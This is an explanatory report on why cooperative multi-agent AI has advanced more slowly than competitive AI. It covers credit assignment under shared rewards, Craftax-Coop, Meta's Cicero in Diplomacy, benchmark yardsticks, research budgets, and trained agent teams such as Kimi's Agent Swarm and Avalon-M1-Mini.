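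Sharing a reward makes learning harder because each player has to detect the effect of its own actions amid the variation in everyone's scores. Suppose each of n players earns a score that varies independently from game to game with standard deviation s, and one player tries an action that raises its own score by d. If that player sees only its own score, it has to detect d against noise of size s. If it sees the team's total, the noise grows to s√n. The number of games needed to detect the improvement is proportional to (noise/d)², so the shared reward requires n times as many games, or four times as many for a team of four.

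Returns also fell somewhat under individual rewards, where this problem doesn't arise. The players competed for resources, and each collected less food, water and stone as the team grew, even though the researchers had increased the number of animals and enemies to match.

Most of the difficulty seems to come from the game itself. When the study appeared, the best single-player agent averaged only 18 percent of the maximum in the original Craftax. It had no teammates to coordinate or share credit with, so the low team scores aren't strong evidence that cooperation makes the game hard. Scores from Craftax-Classic, an older and easier version, aren't comparable. In *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (2026), a standard single agent earned almost every achievement in Craftax-Classic after 10 billion steps, although it found a diamond in only 35 percent of games.

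Craftax-Coop shows teamwork more directly. Al Omari and colleagues used it to compare MAPPO with two other methods, and all three finished with similar returns. MAPPO's players cooperated better in one respect, trading most and making the most stone swords, but they had the lowest final return.

Most agents died of hunger or thirst. Health declines long after an agent neglects to collect food, so the agents had trouble connecting the two. When the researchers added a small immediate reward for gaining food or water and a matching penalty for losing it, returns rose noticeably. The added signal solved a problem of delayed feedback, which an agent playing alone would also face.

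More training with the same method hardly helped. MAPPO's reward rose by only 2 percent of the maximum between 1 billion and 5 billion steps, and fewer than 2 percent of its games reached the third level. The weaker-pressure explanation predicts that agents will stall like this, with most of the game still ahead of them. But the single-player agents, which had neither rivals nor partners, also did poorly. Adding a second team that competed for the same resources would help separate the explanations. If both teams then got further into the game, a lack of pressure was probably part of the problem.

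### Ways to assign credit

If credit assignment is a major obstacle, agents should learn better when they know what each contributed. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) proposes training each language agent on its marginal contribution to the team's result. For example, if a team solves 70 percent of problems with an agent and 65 percent without it, that agent's contribution is 5 percentage points. *From Delegation to Coordination* (2026) uses a language model to judge each sub-agent's report on a research task. The judgement affects how the team's result counts towards that sub-agent's training, but doesn't change the team's reward.

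Such corrections aren't always necessary. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work on cooperative StarCraft battles in which a simple method using only the team's reward matched methods designed to assign credit. OpenAI Five also learned from a largely shared reward, with an enormous amount of practice. Credit assignment slows learning, but these results suggest that enough training can often make up for it.

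Dependence on partners is harder to overcome through more practice. If a Hanabi program gives hints that a new partner can't understand, playing another billion games with the same partner won't fix the problem.

### Cicero and the need for human data

Diplomacy combines alliance and rivalry. Seven players each control one of Europe's great powers before the First World War and compete for 34 supply centres. A player who controls 18 wins. Players negotiate in private before each turn and then write their orders at the same time. All units are equally strong, so one army can't drive another out without the support of a second unit, which may belong to another player.

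Suppose Germany promises to support a French attack on an Italian army. With that support, France attacks with a strength of 2 against 1 and succeeds. If Germany breaks its promise, the attack fails at 1 against 1, and Germany may be able to move into territory that France left undefended. The rules don't enforce promises. The seven players compete for a fixed total, but any two can gain together at the expense of the others, so each pair is in a mixed-motive game.

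Researchers at Meta built Cicero to play the full game of Diplomacy, including the negotiation. They trained its language model on about 40,000 online games that included messages between players. A separate planning component estimated what the other players would do and chose Cicero's orders, and the language model then wrote messages to fit the plan.

The planner searched for strong moves without straying too far from human play. In simplified form, it chose an action a with probability proportional to h(a) × exp(Q(a)/λ), where h(a) is the probability that a person would choose the action, Q(a) is its estimated value, and a larger λ keeps play closer to human habits. If people choose one order 80 percent of the time and another 20 percent, and the second has an estimated value 0.1 higher, a planner with λ = 0.1 would choose the second about 40 percent of the time.

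Meta's researchers had a reason to stay close to human play. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021), they had trained an agent entirely by self-play on a version of the game without messages, and its play was incompatible with that of agents trained on human games. AlphaGo Zero had surpassed its predecessors at Go without any human games, but a Diplomacy player that doesn't understand its neighbours' habits will struggle to find allies. This supports the explanation that cooperation is harder to learn, particularly the part about dependence on partners.

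Cicero played 40 games of Diplomacy in an anonymous online league and averaged more than twice the score of its human opponents. A game with mixed motives can therefore produce a celebrated result when it has a league of human players, a clear score and the backing of a large laboratory. This supports the explanations based on yardsticks and effort. It provides little evidence about the explanation based on weaker pressure, because every game of Diplomacy has plenty of rivals.

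It is less clear that Cicero succeeded by cooperating well. For *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), Wongkamjan and colleagues ran about two dozen further games between Cicero and people. Cicero consistently outplayed its opponents, but the researchers found that it relied mainly on strategy and had limited ability to persuade or deceive. The final score reflected its whole performance, which was mostly tactical.

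### Finding a yardstick for cooperation

In a competitive game, researchers can measure a system against a known champion, and anyone can understand what it means to win. But a team that gets a near-perfect score in Hanabi hasn't beaten anyone, and Melting Pot's bots provide only a fixed standard for comparison.

Measuring cooperation separately from success creates another problem, because a method can score higher on one and lower on the other. *DecArena* (2026), a benchmark for large groups of language agents without a central coordinator, reports both scores. With the model Muse Glimmer 30B, one method scored 5.3 for success and 50.6 for collaboration quality, while another scored 20.6 and 37.7. Anyone reporting a headline result would have to decide which method did better. The same problem arises in Craftax-Coop, where agents trained with MAPPO traded often but were unsuccessful.

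A single agent with the same resources would be a natural baseline for a cooperative team. If the team does better, cooperation has added something, and the comparison gives one number that people can try to raise. The single agent must get as much computing time as the whole team, because otherwise the team could do better just by using more of it.

The lack of a single measure of progress can explain why progress gets little attention, but not why agents make so little of it. The Craftax teams had such a measure, the percentage of the maximum reward, and their scores stayed low.

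### Where the effort went

In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), Dafoe and colleagues argued that AI researchers should make cooperation an explicit field of study. They pointed out that many of the best-known achievements were in games of pure conflict, although people's most important problems usually involve some common interest. Six years later, Downes and colleagues were still calling for mixed-motive settings that shape agents during training, rather than only test them afterwards.

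Neither argument measures how much research effort each area received, and Pant and Yu give no count to support their remark that mixed-motive games get less coverage. They name several established cooperative benchmarks, including Hanabi, Overcooked and team battles in StarCraft, so researchers haven't neglected purely cooperative games. There is a stronger case that they have neglected mixed-motive games.

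Budgets indicate the difference better. Pant and Yu tested 16 learning algorithms on 20 mixed-motive games, with three kinds of reward and seven repetitions, for about $10,500. Al Omari and colleagues could train four Craftax players for 250 million steps in 57 minutes, using a simple method on a single graphics processor. At that rate, a billion steps would take under four hours. OpenAI used a large cluster of machines for ten months to train the Dota 2 team that beat OG.

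These projects had different aims, since a benchmark is more useful when other researchers can afford to run it. Still, given this comparison, the Craftax scores don't establish the limit of what cooperative training can achieve. They also don't show that more money alone would be enough, because MAPPO gained so little from five times as much training.

Lower spending on cooperation may itself be partly a consequence of the other explanations. A laboratory that wants to demonstrate progress has good reason to choose a game with a famous champion and a method that reliably improves with practice, and zero-sum games offered both.

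### Successes under another name

Laboratories have begun to spend heavily on cooperation because several language agents working in parallel can finish a long task sooner than one. The agents' successes tend to appear as results in mathematics or software, so they are easy to overlook as evidence about cooperation.

The most prominent example is OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about the equations of fluid flow. According to Zarov and colleagues, the group that produced the proof had about 10,000 agents working at once, and they could message one another. Human researchers decided which version of the problem each group received, moved agents between problems and passed insights between groups. Nobody tried the problem with a single agent, so we can't tell how much the agents gained from working together. The result is also not evidence that cooperation had taught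 them anything during training.

Moonshot, the company behind the Kimi models, does train for teamwork. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) introduced Agent Swarm, in which an orchestrator divides a task among sub-agents that work in parallel. Moonshot trains only the orchestrator, which Kimi's *K2.6 Agent Swarm [Beta]* compares to training a coach while freezing the players. The orchestrator's reward depends on the quality of the result, how much the sub-agents work in parallel, and how many sub-tasks they complete. This discourages it from giving all the work to one sub-agent or inventing pointless tasks.

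Frozen sub-agents can't adapt to the orchestrator, so Agent Swarm fails the first test of an autocurriculum. It supports the explanation that cooperation is harder to learn, because Moonshot chose the design partly to avoid unclear credit assignment and unstable training. Other laboratories may train teams without saying so. In May 2026, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* listed Kimi K2.5 as the only industrial system in its collection whose makers had publicly described training an orchestrator this way.

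Later in the year, DeepSeek went further with *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026). According to Zarov and colleagues, its training rewards a team for its result, adds a bonus for collaboration and subtracts a penalty for delay. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) used this model to compare teams of ten with equal numbers of independent agents on eight tasks, and the results were mixed. Teams led throughout on two tasks, and on a third their lead shrank from 11 percent with 10 agents to 2 percent with 100. Independent agents were slightly ahead on one task and led for part of another, and the remaining three were ties.

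### A company of nine agents

Avalon-M1-Mini, from the company General Reasoning, is the clearest case of a language-model team that learned from one shared reward. Copies of the same 120-billion-parameter model act as a chief executive and up to eight specialists. The chief executive hires the specialists and assigns their roles, and the agents coordinate through shared files and a message board. Every agent receives the same training signal, which depends on the team's result and includes no estimate of each agent's contribution.

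Zarov and colleagues trained the model on 147 environments, including software projects, financial simulations and research tasks. A deadline gave the agents a reason to divide the work. Over 200 training steps, the teams' average score on 16 tests not used in training rose from 46.3 to 51.8 percent.

The researchers then compared a team with three alternatives: a single agent, a single agent that had to write as much text as the whole team, and eight agents that worked alone before the same model picked the best answer. Six of the tests show how much the results varied.

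| Task | Team of up to eight specialists | Single agent | Single agent, same amount of text | Eight independent agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical proofs | 39.0% | 23.8% | 38.8% | 34.8% |
| Professional work | 37.0% | 21.4% | 33.0% | 25.2% |
| Research reports | 57.4% | 50.5% | 56.0% | 50.4% |
| Finding facts by search | 28.0% | 19.3% | 20.7% | 35.8% |
| Command-line tasks | 41.6% | 48.3% | 42.7% | 49.4% |
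| Difficult coding tasks | 23.5% | 27.5% | 29.4% | 25.5% |

On the 11 tests where the team beat the ordinary single agent, the single agent with the larger text budget achieved about four fifths of the same gain. Most of the accuracy gain therefore came from doing more work, which did not require partners. The team's main advantage was speed, as the researchers estimated that it finished in about a third of the time.

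The agents did learn new ways to organise themselves. In software projects, the share of specialists hired as leads rose from about 1 to 11 percent. These leads wrote much of the central code while others tested and extended it. The share of teams in which one member reviewed another's work rose from 40 to 67 percent. Both changes also appeared on tasks outside training. Two other models that had not trained in this setting generally scored lower as teams than as single agents, possibly because they were unfamiliar with the team's tools.

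By the four tests, this is only partly an autocurriculum. The copies adapted to one another and learned skills that carried over to new tasks. But the designers penalised teams that hired too few specialists, gradually extended the deadline from two hours to just over five, and used automatic rules to favour tasks on which the model was making progress. The model had also been trained on a lot of text about how human companies work. Because all the agents share one network, the study doesn't show how well any of them would work with an unfamiliar partner.

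Success as a team didn't make the agents more cooperative elsewhere. At several points in training, Zarov and colleagues had eight copies play a Stag Hunt. The hunt succeeded only if at least six chose stag, while choosing hare guaranteed 4 tokens. The share choosing stag fell from 98 to 56 percent during training. The agents' written reasoning referred more often to the safety of the guaranteed reward but did not become more selfish. In a public goods game without punishment, average contributions rose to 81 percent midway through training, dropped to 31 percent and recovered only to about half. When players could punish one another, contributions stayed between 94 and 97 percent.

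Avalon counts as a success for training with a shared reward and weakens the claim that credit assignment makes such training impractical. It is weaker evidence that cooperation taught the model more than solitary practice would have. Testing this would require General Reasoning to train a single agent in the same environments with the same amount of compute, which Zarov and colleagues say they couldn't afford.
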